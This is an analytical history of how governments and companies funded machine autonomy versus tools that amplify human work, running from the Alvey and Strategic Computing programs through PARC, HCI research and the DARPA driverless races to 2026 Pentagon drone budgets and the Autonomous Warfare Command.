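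The interface program had funding but few supporters. Its director, Chris Barrow, called it "a bit of a Cinderella". Microelectronics had supporters in the Ministry of Defence, and AI had them in the Science and Engineering Research Council, which had planned an AI program before Alvey began. Interface research had no comparable patron and no settled community of experts. It combined psychology, ergonomics and other subjects, and Ringrose describes the result as a "rag-bag" of projects. The program created three research centers, but Brian Oakley, who ran Alvey, said the area lacked clear and obtainable objectives.

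Alvey's approach to spending helped AI's supporters. Oakley feared that the Treasury would take back any unspent money and urged his directors to "spend, spend, spend". By July 1985 they had allocated £133 million to 192 projects, according to Hansard (1985). Fields with proposals ready had an advantage. AI researchers submitted good ones promptly, while large electronics companies were often late, and Alvey moved some of the money for integrated circuits to AI. Even so, the companies that had helped design and run Alvey did very well, including GEC, which received about £23 million.

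This supports the field-building explanation, because an organized community helped AI obtain more than its original allocation and gave its research more direction. But interface research still received a comparable sum, because the committee had made it one of the four areas at the outset. Manchester's evaluators judged that Alvey had largely met its technical objectives, though its overall results were mixed.

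### From AI to high-performance computing

DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, in addition to funding its existing computing research. *ARPA and SCI* labels the total as 1993 dollars, but the round figure probably mixes dollars of different years because the spending was spread over a decade. The total covers chips and parallel computers as well as AI.

According to the National Research Council, Strategic Computing raised federal spending on AI from $57 million to $106 million in 1984, and from $159 million to $274 million in 1988. About 60 percent of the program's money went to industry, and most of the main contractors for software and AI were established defense companies. University laboratories gained less than the totals suggest. DARPA's spending on basic AI research rose from $22 million in 1984 to $44 million in 1987, then fell to $36 million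 in 1988.

The AI winter of the late 1980s began in the market while federal funding was still near its peak. Strategic Computing had attracted venture capital to companies that sold expert systems and Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the Lisp language. The Lisp-machine business collapsed as ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved. Customers also found expert systems brittle, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. Many companies kept using expert systems for narrow tasks, but the industry that investors had hoped for did not appear.

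Money had become tighter at DARPA too. Congress passed a deficit-reduction law in 1985 that essentially stopped the Reagan buildup and disrupted Strategic Computing. The program's managers had to decide what to keep, and some parts had succeeded more than others. Researchers had shown that large numbers of processors could work together, as Kahn had hoped. But faster computers did little for expert systems, because their designers did not know how to organize tens of thousands of rules so that people could still understand and maintain them. Computer vision had improved less than DARPA expected because researchers likewise lacked good methods for interpreting camera images.

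DARPA kept the successful hardware research and renamed the effort high-performance computing. Its managers replaced the goal of machine intelligence with "grand challenges" such as predicting the weather and displaying scientific data. This was a move toward amplification by the test of who decides, because scientists would choose the problems and interpret the results. There is no sign that DARPA made the change for that reason. It was backing what worked, as the performance explanation would predict, although in this case performance counted against autonomy.

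Roland, who wrote his history with Philip Shiman, concludes that Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it promised, despite some remarkable technical successes. He blames poor connections between layers of research. Advances in one layer seldom reached the next in time, and applications used whatever was available. His account has unusual authority because DARPA commissioned it and then withdrew its support, though he and Shiman never had complete access to the agency's records. *ARPA and SCI* accepts most of their account but argues that they pay too much attention to managers. It contends that expert systems and autonomous vehicles would have fallen short under any managers, because the methods and computing power they needed did not exist.

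The program's best financial return may have come from DART, a planning system the Defense Department used to organize logistics for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland credits it with saving more than Strategic Computing had cost. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, said it had repaid 30 years of spending on AI within months. Reis had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but even Roland's estimate would mean that a program to build intelligent machines recovered its cost through a tool for military planners.

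## Amplification moves to industry, 1970–2000

While DARPA was trying to build intelligent machines in the 1980s, companies began selling amplification to millions of people. Bill Gates of Microsoft said in 1998 that the personal computer industry had grown up "without any government involvement". Glenn Fong disputes this in a chapter of *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019). He traces the industry's best-known ideas to researchers whom ARPA and other government agencies had supported.

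### From ARPA's contractors to the Macintosh

Xerox, which made its money from photocopiers, opened PARC in 1970 to prepare for offices that used less paper. Robert Taylor staffed PARC's Computer Science Laboratory largely from groups that ARPA had funded. About a dozen people came from Engelbart's laboratory, including Bill English, whom Taylor offered the chance to "reproduce NLS, or something like it". In 1968 Taylor and Licklider had described a computer for each user, with a large screen, a keyboard and a mouse, and in 1971 Taylor proposed that PARC build one.

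| Researcher | ARPA-funded group | Work at PARC | Later employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Kay | University of Utah | Overlapping windows | Atari, then Apple |
| Larry Tesler | Stanford | A word processor with "cut" and "paste" commands | Apple |
| Charles Simonyi | Berkeley and Stanford | The Alto's first word processor | Microsoft |
| Charles Thacker | Berkeley | Chief designer of the Alto | Microsoft |

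PARC completed the machine, called the Alto, in 1973. Its screen could show a full page, and the computer controlled each of the screen's half a million dots separately, so a document looked almost the same on screen as in print. A user could open several windows at once, point with a three-button mouse and send email.

Xerox built nearly 2,000 Altos, but each cost more than $16,000 to make, far too much for a mass market. The Star, a commercial version that Xerox introduced in 1981, also failed. Other companies did better with the same ideas. In December 1979 PARC's staff demonstrated the Alto to Apple, which had agreed to sell Xerox $1 million of its shares. Apple then redesigned the Lisa, a computer it was already developing, around a graphical display and a mouse, and reused much of that work in the 1984 Macintosh. About 15 people from PARC eventually moved to Apple. Simonyi joined Microsoft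 in 1981 and described his job there as spreading the "PARC virus", though Microsoft had no fully functional graphical interface until 1990.

The World Wide Web also combined public research with private products. It ran on the internet, which had grown out of the ARPANET, and it became popular only after the Mosaic and Netscape browsers gave it a graphical interface. Jim Clark, who co-founded Netscape, had trained in Utah's ARPA-funded program. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, said in 1995 that people now largely had Bush's memex on their desks.

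The chapter in Bonvillian and colleagues shows that public money trained many of the industry's leading designers and paid for early versions of what they sold, but it doesn't show that public money created the industry. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) also traces the graphical interface to SRI's work for ARPA, but adds that companies had to spend enormous sums on developing, manufacturing and selling products. Companies also developed affordable computers separately from ARPA's researchers, who had worked out a good way to use a computer. The Altair 8800, for example, a hobbyist's machine of the 1970s, had no screen or keyboard, and its owner programmed it by flipping switches.

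### What the products left out

Companies kept the mouse, windows and on-screen text editing, but dropped Engelbart's assumption that people would train to use a powerful system. PARC's designers thought users cared about their work, not the computer, so they tried to make the computer as unobtrusive as possible. Engelbart's users had learned a five-key device as well as the mouse, whereas Apple reduced the mouse to a single button.

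Features that made software easy to learn sometimes slowed down experienced users. To print a document on the Xerox system, for instance, a user had to drag its icon onto a printer icon, when a key command would have been enough.

The new products also changed people's tools without changing their working methods. PARC's screen imitated an office, with folders, filing cabinets and in-baskets, so that a newcomer would recognize everything on it. Engelbart had expected the largest gains to come from changing tools and methods together. A computer that imitates paper is easier to sell because the buyer doesn't have to reorganize anything, but it probably gives up much of that gain.

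Shared work survived in a reduced form. People could exchange email and files over a network, but Apple and Microsoft designed the Macintosh and Windows for one person at a time, without the shared display that Engelbart had demonstrated in 1968. The Web linked far more documents than NLS had, but its pages could move or disappear, unlike the entries in Engelbart's Journal.

Many researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) also turned their attention to beginners. According to Grudin, those who published at CHI, the field's main conference, were mostly interested in people who chose to use a computer, often for the first time. These researchers watched small groups try a design and looked for its major faults. Specialists in human factors, an older field that fits equipment to its operators, trained their subjects before running controlled experiments that could detect smaller effects.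 In the 1980s, the American and British governments paid for a good deal of human-factors research to get more people to use speech and expert systems, but these attempts were largely unsuccessful.

### Grudin's account of a rivalry

Grudin, an HCI researcher who worked in several AI groups, thinks that HCI and AI competed for money and students, so HCI languished when AI was doing well and grew during AI winters. AI researchers' forecasts contributed to this. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Anyone who believed that had little reason to work on better screen layouts in the meantime. In the 1980s AI researchers regularly announced that people would soon talk to their computers, which implied that research on other ways of using them was largely pointless.

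Grudin observes that influential HCI laboratories formed at PARC, IBM, Digital Equipment, Bell Labs, a British psychology unit and the University of California, San Diego, during the first AI winter. In the AI boom that followed, he worked at MCC, an AI research consortium founded in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. MCC turned down some HCI proposals because they didn't promise to increase productivity tenfold. It did support CYC, an AI project whose leader, Douglas Lenat, promised in 1984 that a machine would be educating itself within ten years.

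Lawrence Roberts had used a similar standard at ARPA when he told MIT to stop spending its money on compilers. This standard puts amplification research at a disadvantage because its gains can be measured, which is nearly the opposite of the measurable-results explanation. Someone who has tested a better menu knows roughly how much time it saves, and the saving is rarely 90 percent. Nobody could yet test a machine that educates itself, so its designers were free to promise far more. However, MCC's refusals are weaker evidence of hostility to HCI, because the consortium also hired many HCI researchers for AI-related projects.

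The most direct evidence that AI and HCI competed for funding is Grudin's account of the National Science Foundation (NSF) in the early 1990s. He says the NSF redirected much of its Human Interaction Program's budget to AI. One program manager told him he was proudest of doubling the funding for research on computers that understand ordinary language. After researchers on multiagent systems, in which several AI programs work together, lost their DARPA funding, they quietly persuaded an NSF manager to give them a significant part of the budget for collaboration systems. The associate director was dismayed to find out. Grudin gives no dollar amounts and doesn't name the managers, so it is hard to tell how much HCI lost.

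If the story is right, AI and HCI did compete for funding, but not in a pattern of alternating seasons. AI was in a winter at the time, when HCI should have been gaining at its expense. But AI had enough tenured professors to look for new sponsors after DARPA withdrew, and they got some of the money from HCI's budget. This supports the field-building explanation, since an established discipline could protect itself in a bad year by drawing on a newer one's budget.

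Some of the other dates also fit poorly. Xerox founded PARC and completed the Alto before the first AI winter, and ARPA's support for the leading AI centers didn't fall much even then. Companies owned four of the six HCI laboratories on the list, so cuts at ARPA are unlikely to have freed money for those four. HCI researchers formed their professional society, SIGCHI, in 1982 and held its first conference in 1983, just as the AI boom was beginning. Most attendees were psychologists and human-factors engineers, so HCI was probably not competing with AI for many computer science students then.

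The two fields also shared some leading figures. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, wrote an early and widely used HCI textbook with Stuart Card and Thomas Moran, according to *Oral history interview with Stuart Card*.

### Cheaper computers

Falling prices can explain most of HCI's growth without any rivalry with AI. While computers were expensive, most users were programmers or people who had to use them for their jobs. Large numbers of people began to choose computers for themselves only when they could buy one for their home or desk. Grudin notes that graphical interfaces had existed since the early 1960s, but that CHI researchers turned to them only after they succeeded commercially in 1985. The Macintosh then brought computer scientists into the field. AI was also booming in 1985, when 150 American companies invested an estimated $2 billion in it, so HCI should have stagnated if the two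 fields were strict rivals.

Cheap computers gave HCI researchers millions of users to study, but they also added to AI's troubles by helping to ruin the companies that made Lisp machines. The two fields would therefore have seemed to take turns even if neither had taken anything from the other. Between 4,000 and 5,000 people attended the main American AI conference each year from 1986 to 1988, but fewer than 2,000 did in 1991. During the 1990s many computer science departments added HCI to their core curriculum and hired people to teach it.

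Total research funding was also growing, so one field could expand without shrinking the other. According to the National Research Council, federal support for university computer science research rose from $65 million in 1976 to $350 million in 1995, after adjusting for inflation. Over nearly the same period, the number of university computer science and engineering departments rose from 56 to 148.

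Although total funding grew, projects within a single program still competed because its manager had a limited sum to divide. It also mattered which agency controlled the money. *Military direction of academic CS research*, an opinion article, points out that the NSF paid for most basic research in academic computer science in 1976 but had a much smaller share than the Defense Department by 1985. A larger share of the money was therefore coming from a department that was already a major sponsor of AI. This evidence suggests that HCI became a large field because computers got cheaper, though some of its researchers lost grants because of rivalry for funds.

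### Winograd changes fields

Terry Winograd's career helps test whether money drew people from one field to the other. As a student at MIT from 1968 to 1970, he wrote SHRDLU, one of the most admired AI programs of its time. It followed typed English instructions to move colored blocks on a simulated table, and could explain why it had moved them. Winograd joined Stanford in 1973 and was involved in obtaining money from ARPA's computing office, as he describes in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991). He later gave up AI and directed Stanford's teaching and research on HCI.

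Winograd gave his reasons in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002). One influence was Fernando Flores, a former member of Salvador Allende's government in Chile. Flores had spent three years in prison after the military coup, and the new government would not release him without a job, so two Stanford professors found him a research position. Flores gave Winograd a book on the philosophy of science, and their conversations about it led them to write their own book, published in 1986, in which they rejected the assumption that human intelligence works much like an AI program that manipulates symbols. Winograd has also credited conversations with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI.

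His other reasons were more practical. He had wanted both to understand language and to make computers easier to use, and he came to see that a computer that understands English is not necessarily easy to use. He then spent about five years on philosophical work that belonged to no established field. That work wasn't a viable program for computer science graduate students, who needed something concrete to build, and HCI gave them systems to design. When The Almanac interviewed him in retirement, he said he had begun to think of people "not as cognitive engines, but as beings with needs".

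Lack of money was not one of these reasons. Stanford's AI laboratory had broad grants that didn't require researchers to justify each project, and Winograd published his criticism of AI when the field was close to its peak. He told Vendelø that a good research topic needs funding, an interesting problem and the right moment in the history of science. He thought the moment was wrong for AI because researchers would first have to learn much more about how brains work. He also denied that his political activity had anything to do with the change, although he helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, the group that campaigned against Strategic Computing.

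Winograd later questioned whether AI and HCI were the right sides to compare. In *Shifting viewpoints* (2006), he argued that both fields contain a deeper disagreement between researchers who take a rationalistic approach and those who think as designers. That would help to explain why he could apply much of what he had learned in AI to HCI. Instead of making computers imitate people, he now used studies of how people think to make computers suit them better.

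### Control or delegation

By 1997 the argument over autonomy had reached software for ordinary computer users. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated it at two conferences that year. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his name for systems in which a person points at things on the screen, sees the effect within a tenth of a second and can undo it. Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a person's interests and act on them while the person does something else.

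Shneiderman's best argument was that people notice things nobody has thought to program a computer to look for. His group had plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Some of the points formed lines that the researchers took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that police had brought in all these offenders on the same day, in the same county, for possessing drugs. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern. He also thought that people would take responsibility for decisions only if they could predict and control what their computer did. A press release for the second conference, CHI 97, described his side as believing that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment".

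Maes argued that the Web had made complete control impractical. Direct manipulation dated from a time when users were trained and a computer's contents stayed where they had put them. The Web was vast, disorganized and constantly changing, and many of its new users couldn't program a video recorder. She also thought some people would want to delegate a task however good the interface was. She said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, could sell a used CD for its owner. The owner might tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and wait until near the end of two months to cut the price. Kasbah would then negotiate with buyers or their agents.

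Maes and Shneiderman had each chosen tasks that suited their arguments. Maes pointed out that Shneiderman's examples involved professional users and well-organized data. She had deliberately worked on problems where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong Web page, did little harm, because she thought an agent that was always right would be very hard to make. When a member of the audience asked about medical systems and cockpits, Shneiderman replied that operators who can't predict an automatic system are likely to switch it off in an emergency, even if it might have helped them. Maes made no comparable argument for using agents in such settings.

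Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents should complement direct manipulation and that people must be able to understand and bypass them. Shneiderman accepted that adaptive software could be useful out of sight, as when an engine adjusts itself while the driver presses the pedal. Two years later Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher, proposed principles for combining the two approaches and illustrated them with Lookout, a system for scheduling and managing meetings.

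Maes's argument depended partly on industry having already dropped Engelbart's expectation that people would deal with complicated systems by becoming skilled at using them. Once companies were selling computers to people who would never train, delegation became a more attractive way to deal with the same complexity. Making computers easy for beginners helped amplification in the market, but it also strengthened the case for autonomy.

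### Did amplification lose?

Customers in these years mostly preferred amplification. In the debate, Shneiderman listed products that let people query a database or control a spreadsheet in ordinary English. All of them had disappeared from the market, while direct manipulation survived. This fits the performance explanation, though here, as with DARPA's turn to high-performance computing, performance counted against autonomy. Companies tried both approaches. Chris Ahlberg turned the visual search software he had developed with Shneiderman into a commercial product, and Maes helped found Firefly, whose software recommended entertainment.

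Commercial success also changed what governments needed to fund. IBM and AT&T had scaled back their early AI programs when they realized that fundamental research might produce nothing to sell for more than a decade, while federal agencies continued to invest heavily. The National Research Council regards this as a strength of public funding, which can support research that companies won't. But funding what companies won't also tilts public budgets toward autonomy, even if no official prefers it. Once people will buy word processors, a research agency has less reason to fund one, and spending on amplification shifts from government to companies. Some government-funded AI research also reached customers later as amplification, in grammar checkers and dictation software.

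Public funding for HCI continued. According to Bonvillian and colleagues, the NSF's HCI program was supporting 34 universities around 2000, and DARPA's had 11 projects. DARPA had helped fund four of the five projects on the HCI panel at a conference Intel sponsored in March 2000. Some of the research in these programs, such as work on animated characters that could hold a conversation, was as much AI as HCI.

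Much of amplification therefore left public research in these decades because customers would pay for it, not because it had lost. The exception was Engelbart's larger aim of improving how trained groups think and work together. Companies found it easier to sell tools to individuals, ARPA had stopped paying for his research in the 1970s, and, by Grudin's account, AI researchers drew on the NSF's budget for collaboration systems, among others, when their own money ran short.

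## Public money since 2000

By the late 1990s, customers were paying for much of the human amplification that ARPA had once sponsored. In the defense authorization law for fiscal 2001, Congress directed the armed forces toward machine autonomy instead, setting a goal of making a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015.

### A third without crews

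Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee and championed the goal, thought the American public would no longer tolerate heavy casualties. This strongly supports the military-demand explanation. Congress had never been so specific during Strategic Computing. In 2006 it went further and told the Defense Department to adopt a policy of preferring unmanned systems in new programs. Officials would have to certify that an unmanned system could not meet the need before developing a new crewed one.

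Yet in the 2001 law, Congress asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". A pilot in a trailer thousands of miles away can still fly such an aircraft and choose its targets. Congress wanted to keep people out of danger but did not specify how much the machines should decide for themselves.

The military missed both targets. In 2006 the Pentagon ended a joint Air Force and Navy program for unmanned strike aircraft. In 2009 it canceled the Army's Future Combat Systems, which was to include several robotic ground vehicles. Other kinds of unmanned aircraft multiplied. The Congressional Research Service counted about 7,500 of them in 2012, compared with about 10,800 piloted aircraft. But more than 5,000 of the unmanned aircraft were Ravens, small reconnaissance planes that a soldier launches by hand.

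The larger drones did not save much labor. The Air Force needed about 170 people to keep one Predator in the air around the clock, including pilots, mechanics and the analysts who watched its video. In 2011 General Philip Breedlove, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, called finding people for unmanned aircraft the service's leading staffing problem. The military had wanted to put fewer people in danger and to need fewer people overall. Removing the crew from the aircraft reduced the danger but increased the need for staff, which gave the Pentagon a reason to want real autonomy later.

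### Three races

DARPA offered a prize to speed up the development of unmanned ground vehicles. Any American team could enter a vehicle in a race across the Mojave Desert. DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of coordinates shortly before the start, and nobody could steer the vehicles during the race.

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm traveled a little over 7 miles |
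| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, one of them over the 10-hour limit | Stanford's Stanley won $2 million in just under 7 hours |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon's Boss won $2 million in a little over 4 hours |

In DARPA's 2004 driverless vehicle race, Sandstorm got stuck on an embankment after a sharp turn, and DARPA did not award the $1 million prize. In the next race, nineteen months later, all but one of the finalists traveled farther than Sandstorm had.

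Stanley's software was part of what had improved since the Autonomous Land Vehicle of the 1980s, which had trouble with shadows and patches of new asphalt. Lasers on Stanley's roof measured the ground a short distance ahead and identified the parts that were safe to drive on. The software recorded how those parts looked on camera, then searched the rest of the image for similar-looking ground, which let the car see far enough ahead to drive fast. Because the software kept updating its record of the road's appearance, changes of surface were much less of a problem. The team, led by Sebastian Thrun, also used recordings of a person's driving to teach the software which ground was passable. Faster processors and satellite positioning helped too, so better performance explains much of autonomy's revival.

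The 2007 race added traffic. The vehicles had to obey California's driving laws, take turns at intersections, park, and avoid each other and cars driven by people. Stanford won $1 million for second place, and Virginia Tech won $500,000 for third.

Across the three races, DARPA paid out only $5.5 million in prizes. It also paid to run them and gave some of the 2007 teams up to $1 million each for development, but companies such as Volkswagen, General Motors and Caterpillar supplied vehicles, staff or money. A race suited this arrangement because anyone could see who had won. DARPA's managers had also measured performance on roads in the 1980s, but with interim deadlines that pushed Martin Marietta toward shortcuts. In the races, the agency measured only the result and let each team choose its methods.

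The races trained the people who went on to found a private industry. Google began its driverless-car project in 2009 under Thrun and hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. Kyle Vogt, who had worked on a 2004 entry from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded Cruise. David Hall entered the first two races with his own vehicle and then developed a spinning laser sensor, which his company, Velodyne, sold to other teams. Five of the six finishers in 2007 used it.

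This is good evidence for the field-building explanation. Competitors took the place of the academic centers of the 1960s. It is weaker evidence that autonomy served the military, because companies wanted taxis and delivery trucks for mapped roads, while the Army still had no fleet of autonomous combat vehicles in 2015, Congress's deadline.

### Assistants and overloaded operators

During the years of the desert races, DARPA also funded two substantial programs to help people think and work. Dylan Schmorrow managed one of them, Augmented Cognition, which addressed a problem Engelbart had not tried to solve. A computer usually sends information at the same rate whether its user is bored or overwhelmed. DARPA wanted computers to detect the difference through sensors on the user and adjust what they showed.

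The researchers first had to find out whether such sensors worked. Mark St. John and colleagues organized a test in which people played a simplified naval air-defense game while the number of aircraft rose and fell. Eleven research groups supplied 20 measures of mental activity, based on signals such as brain waves, pupil size, heart rate and pressure on the mouse. Eleven of the measures detected changes in how hard the players were working. Industrial teams then tried the approach with drivers, foot soldiers, naval commanders and people supervising several unmanned aircraft.

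Honeywell's system for soldiers delayed less important radio messages when a soldier seemed overloaded. This was amplification, because the soldier still made every tactical decision, but the software chose which messages the soldier heard before making those decisions. A tool that monitors its user closely enough to help can also take over some of the user's judgment.

The second program, Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), ran from 2003 to 2008. Its largest project was CALO, a software assistant for office workers. SRI led the project, which involved about 300 researchers at some two dozen institutions. CALO sorted email, gathered documents for meetings, tracked tasks and learned its user's habits. Accounts usually put its cost at about $150 million. Even if that figure is too high, DARPA spent far more on CALO than it awarded in prizes for driverless vehicles.

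PAL also provides evidence that amplification can be measured when a funder is willing to pay for it. Carnegie Mellon built a smaller assistant, RADAR, under the program. Aaron Steinfeld and colleagues tested it by giving people a backlog of email about a conference whose arrangements had just fallen apart. Some participants had to repair the schedule with ordinary office software, others with RADAR, and others with a version of RADAR without its learned knowledge. People performed better overall when RADAR had that knowledge. The DARPA-funded test took much more work than timing a car, because it needed many participants, a carefully designed crisis and a formula for grading the new schedule.

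PAL reached the public through Siri, a company that SRI spun off in 2007 to develop a commercial assistant. Apple bought it in 2010 and put the assistant on the iPhone the next year. Siri could answer spoken questions and set reminders, leaving the initiative with the user, but it did far less than CALO's designers had hoped. Like Strategic Computing's logistics planner, it was a tool for people built by AI researchers. DARPA's computing office described PAL as research on "cognitive systems", machines that would reason and learn, so a historian who sorted programs by their sponsors' descriptions could easily count it as autonomy.

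Amplification had other successes in these years. Command Post of the Future, which DARPA began in the 1990s, let officers in different places work on the same maps and plans. The 1st Cavalry Division used it in Baghdad in 2004, and the Army later adopted it more widely. The system resembled the shared display Engelbart had shown in 1968.

Privacy was a new obstacle for this kind of research, though not for desert tests of driverless cars. In 2003 DARPA proposed LifeLog, a searchable record of nearly everything a person read, said, saw and did. It resembled Bush's memex, but with automatic collection. Civil-liberties groups objected to a government-sponsored record of private lives, and DARPA dropped the project in early 2004, citing a change in priorities.

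### Teaming

In the mid-2010s the Pentagon adopted a policy that combined machine autonomy with human amplification. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, feared that China and Russia were catching up with American precision weapons. His plan, the Third Offset Strategy, was to regain the advantage through AI and autonomy. The department budgeted about $18 billion for it over five years.

Work described five kinds of system in a speech in December 2015. The first was learning software that would react faster than people, for instance to a cyberattack. The second was software to help commanders make decisions, which he called human-machine collaboration. He also wanted wearable equipment and other aids for individual soldiers, crewed vehicles operating with unmanned ones, and weapons that could keep working when an enemy jammed their communications. Two of the five clearly amplify people,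 and only the first and last depend mainly on machines acting alone. Work predicted that authoritarian governments would prefer full automation because they distrusted their own people, while the United States would gain more by combining people with machines.

The department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. The term "teaming" also leaves open how much the person controls. A pilot who tells a drone to scout ahead has gained a new ability, but the drone chooses its own path and may choose what to look at. Money for such a team pays for both amplification and autonomy, and how much goes to each depends on how often the pilot has to intervene.

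DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program shows how research on human-machine teaming can come to look like research on autonomy. The program aimed to make pilots trust AI enough to let it handle close maneuvering while they managed the wider battle. Its most famous event was a simulated dogfight in August 2020, in which software from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The software had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real aircraft has. The program also put pilots in a jet trainer with sensors that recorded their physical responses, to find out when they trusted the software, but this work drew much less attention. Both kinds of research received funding, but the measurable-results explanation fits at least the difference in publicity, since the dogfight had a clear winner.

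### From Replicator to a new command

The war in Ukraine shifted the military's demand from a few expensive unmanned aircraft to large numbers of cheap ones. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field several thousand autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for it over two fiscal years. By the August 2025 deadline, it had reportedly received only hundreds of systems.

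The Pentagon then created a successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. That request is nearly five times what the federal government spent on computing research in 2024.

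The $54.6 billion request appears in the Pentagon's research and development budget, but most of it is not for research in the ordinary sense. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said that the department can buy equipment with research money as long as it doesn't buy a large lot of one thing. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said that the more than $70 billion requested for drones and defenses against them was "all going into existing systems and technologies". Counting the $54.6 billion as research would make every other sponsor's funding in this history look trivial.

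Much of the money would not buy autonomy either. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down a $53.6 billion drone request that probably covers most of the same money.

| Purpose | Amount ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defending against unmanned systems | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under threat of attack | 13.5 | 25% |
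| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Only the $4.5 billion is explicitly for autonomy. Some of the unmanned systems will also have autonomous functions, but others may be as simple as the small drones in a separate Army program. The Army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 of these drones over two years, or less than $3,000 each. A soldier can pilot this kind of drone by video for the entire flight. "Unmanned" therefore still covers both remote control and autonomy, as it did in the 2001 law.

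In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a command for robotic warfare, led by a four-star general, in its version of the annual defense policy bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it will have "service-like authorities", including some control over what it buys, and will bring operators and engineers together so that they can adapt equipment quickly. Hegseth said that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and that no single type of drone wins wars. The services are also creating career paths for robotics specialists.

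A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a memo of November 30 scheduled to begin operating on October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. A new combatant command needs authorization in law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

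### What Congress has actually provided

As of early December 2026, Congress had not approved the money. The administration sought $1.15 trillion of its $1.5 trillion defense request through annual appropriations and the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. In October Hegseth said the Pentagon needed roughly $50 billion from reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems, which he called a one-time investment. Oliverio cautions that this may not be the same money as the drone request. However, the sums are so close that most of the drone request very likely depends on reconciliation.

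| Stage | Amount for DAWG or autonomous systems | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million for DAWG | Received |
| Fiscal 2027 request | Up to $54.6 billion for DAWG | Requested |
| Hegseth's reconciliation request | Roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems | Not passed |
| Senate committee's spending bill | An additional $3 billion for DAWG | Not passed |

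The new command's start-up money was to come from the reconciliation bill, whose passage was already in doubt in October (Myers 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). Democrats then won the House in the November elections, and by November 4 the command was among the projects that could "crumble without funding" (Myers 2026, *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress*). Two weeks later, House Republicans called the $350 billion package dead on arrival unless it also cut spending (Santaliz 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). John Thune, the Senate majority leader, still described reconciliation as an option but wanted to explore a deal with Democrats.

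That deal was taking shape on December 3, eight days before the government's funding was due to expire. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Thune had begun the procedure for a package combining a temporary spending measure with the defense policy bill. Senate Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that would add money for munitions and other Pentagon needs but could block funding for offensive operations against Iran. The two parties had not agreed on a full-year defense budget, and the policy bill would not provide one, because it authorizes spending without supplying the money. The $1.15 trillion that the House narrowly approved in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*) was also an authorization.

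Senate appropriators had offered much less for drones. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* summarizes a bill with $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including the extra $3 billion for DAWG. The same bill has about $14 billion for the F-35, a crewed fighter. The services may have further drone money elsewhere in their budgets, so the two figures aren't a full comparison of crewed and unmanned aircraft. The $3 billion is about 5 percent of what the administration wanted for DAWG, but 13 times what the group received in 2026.

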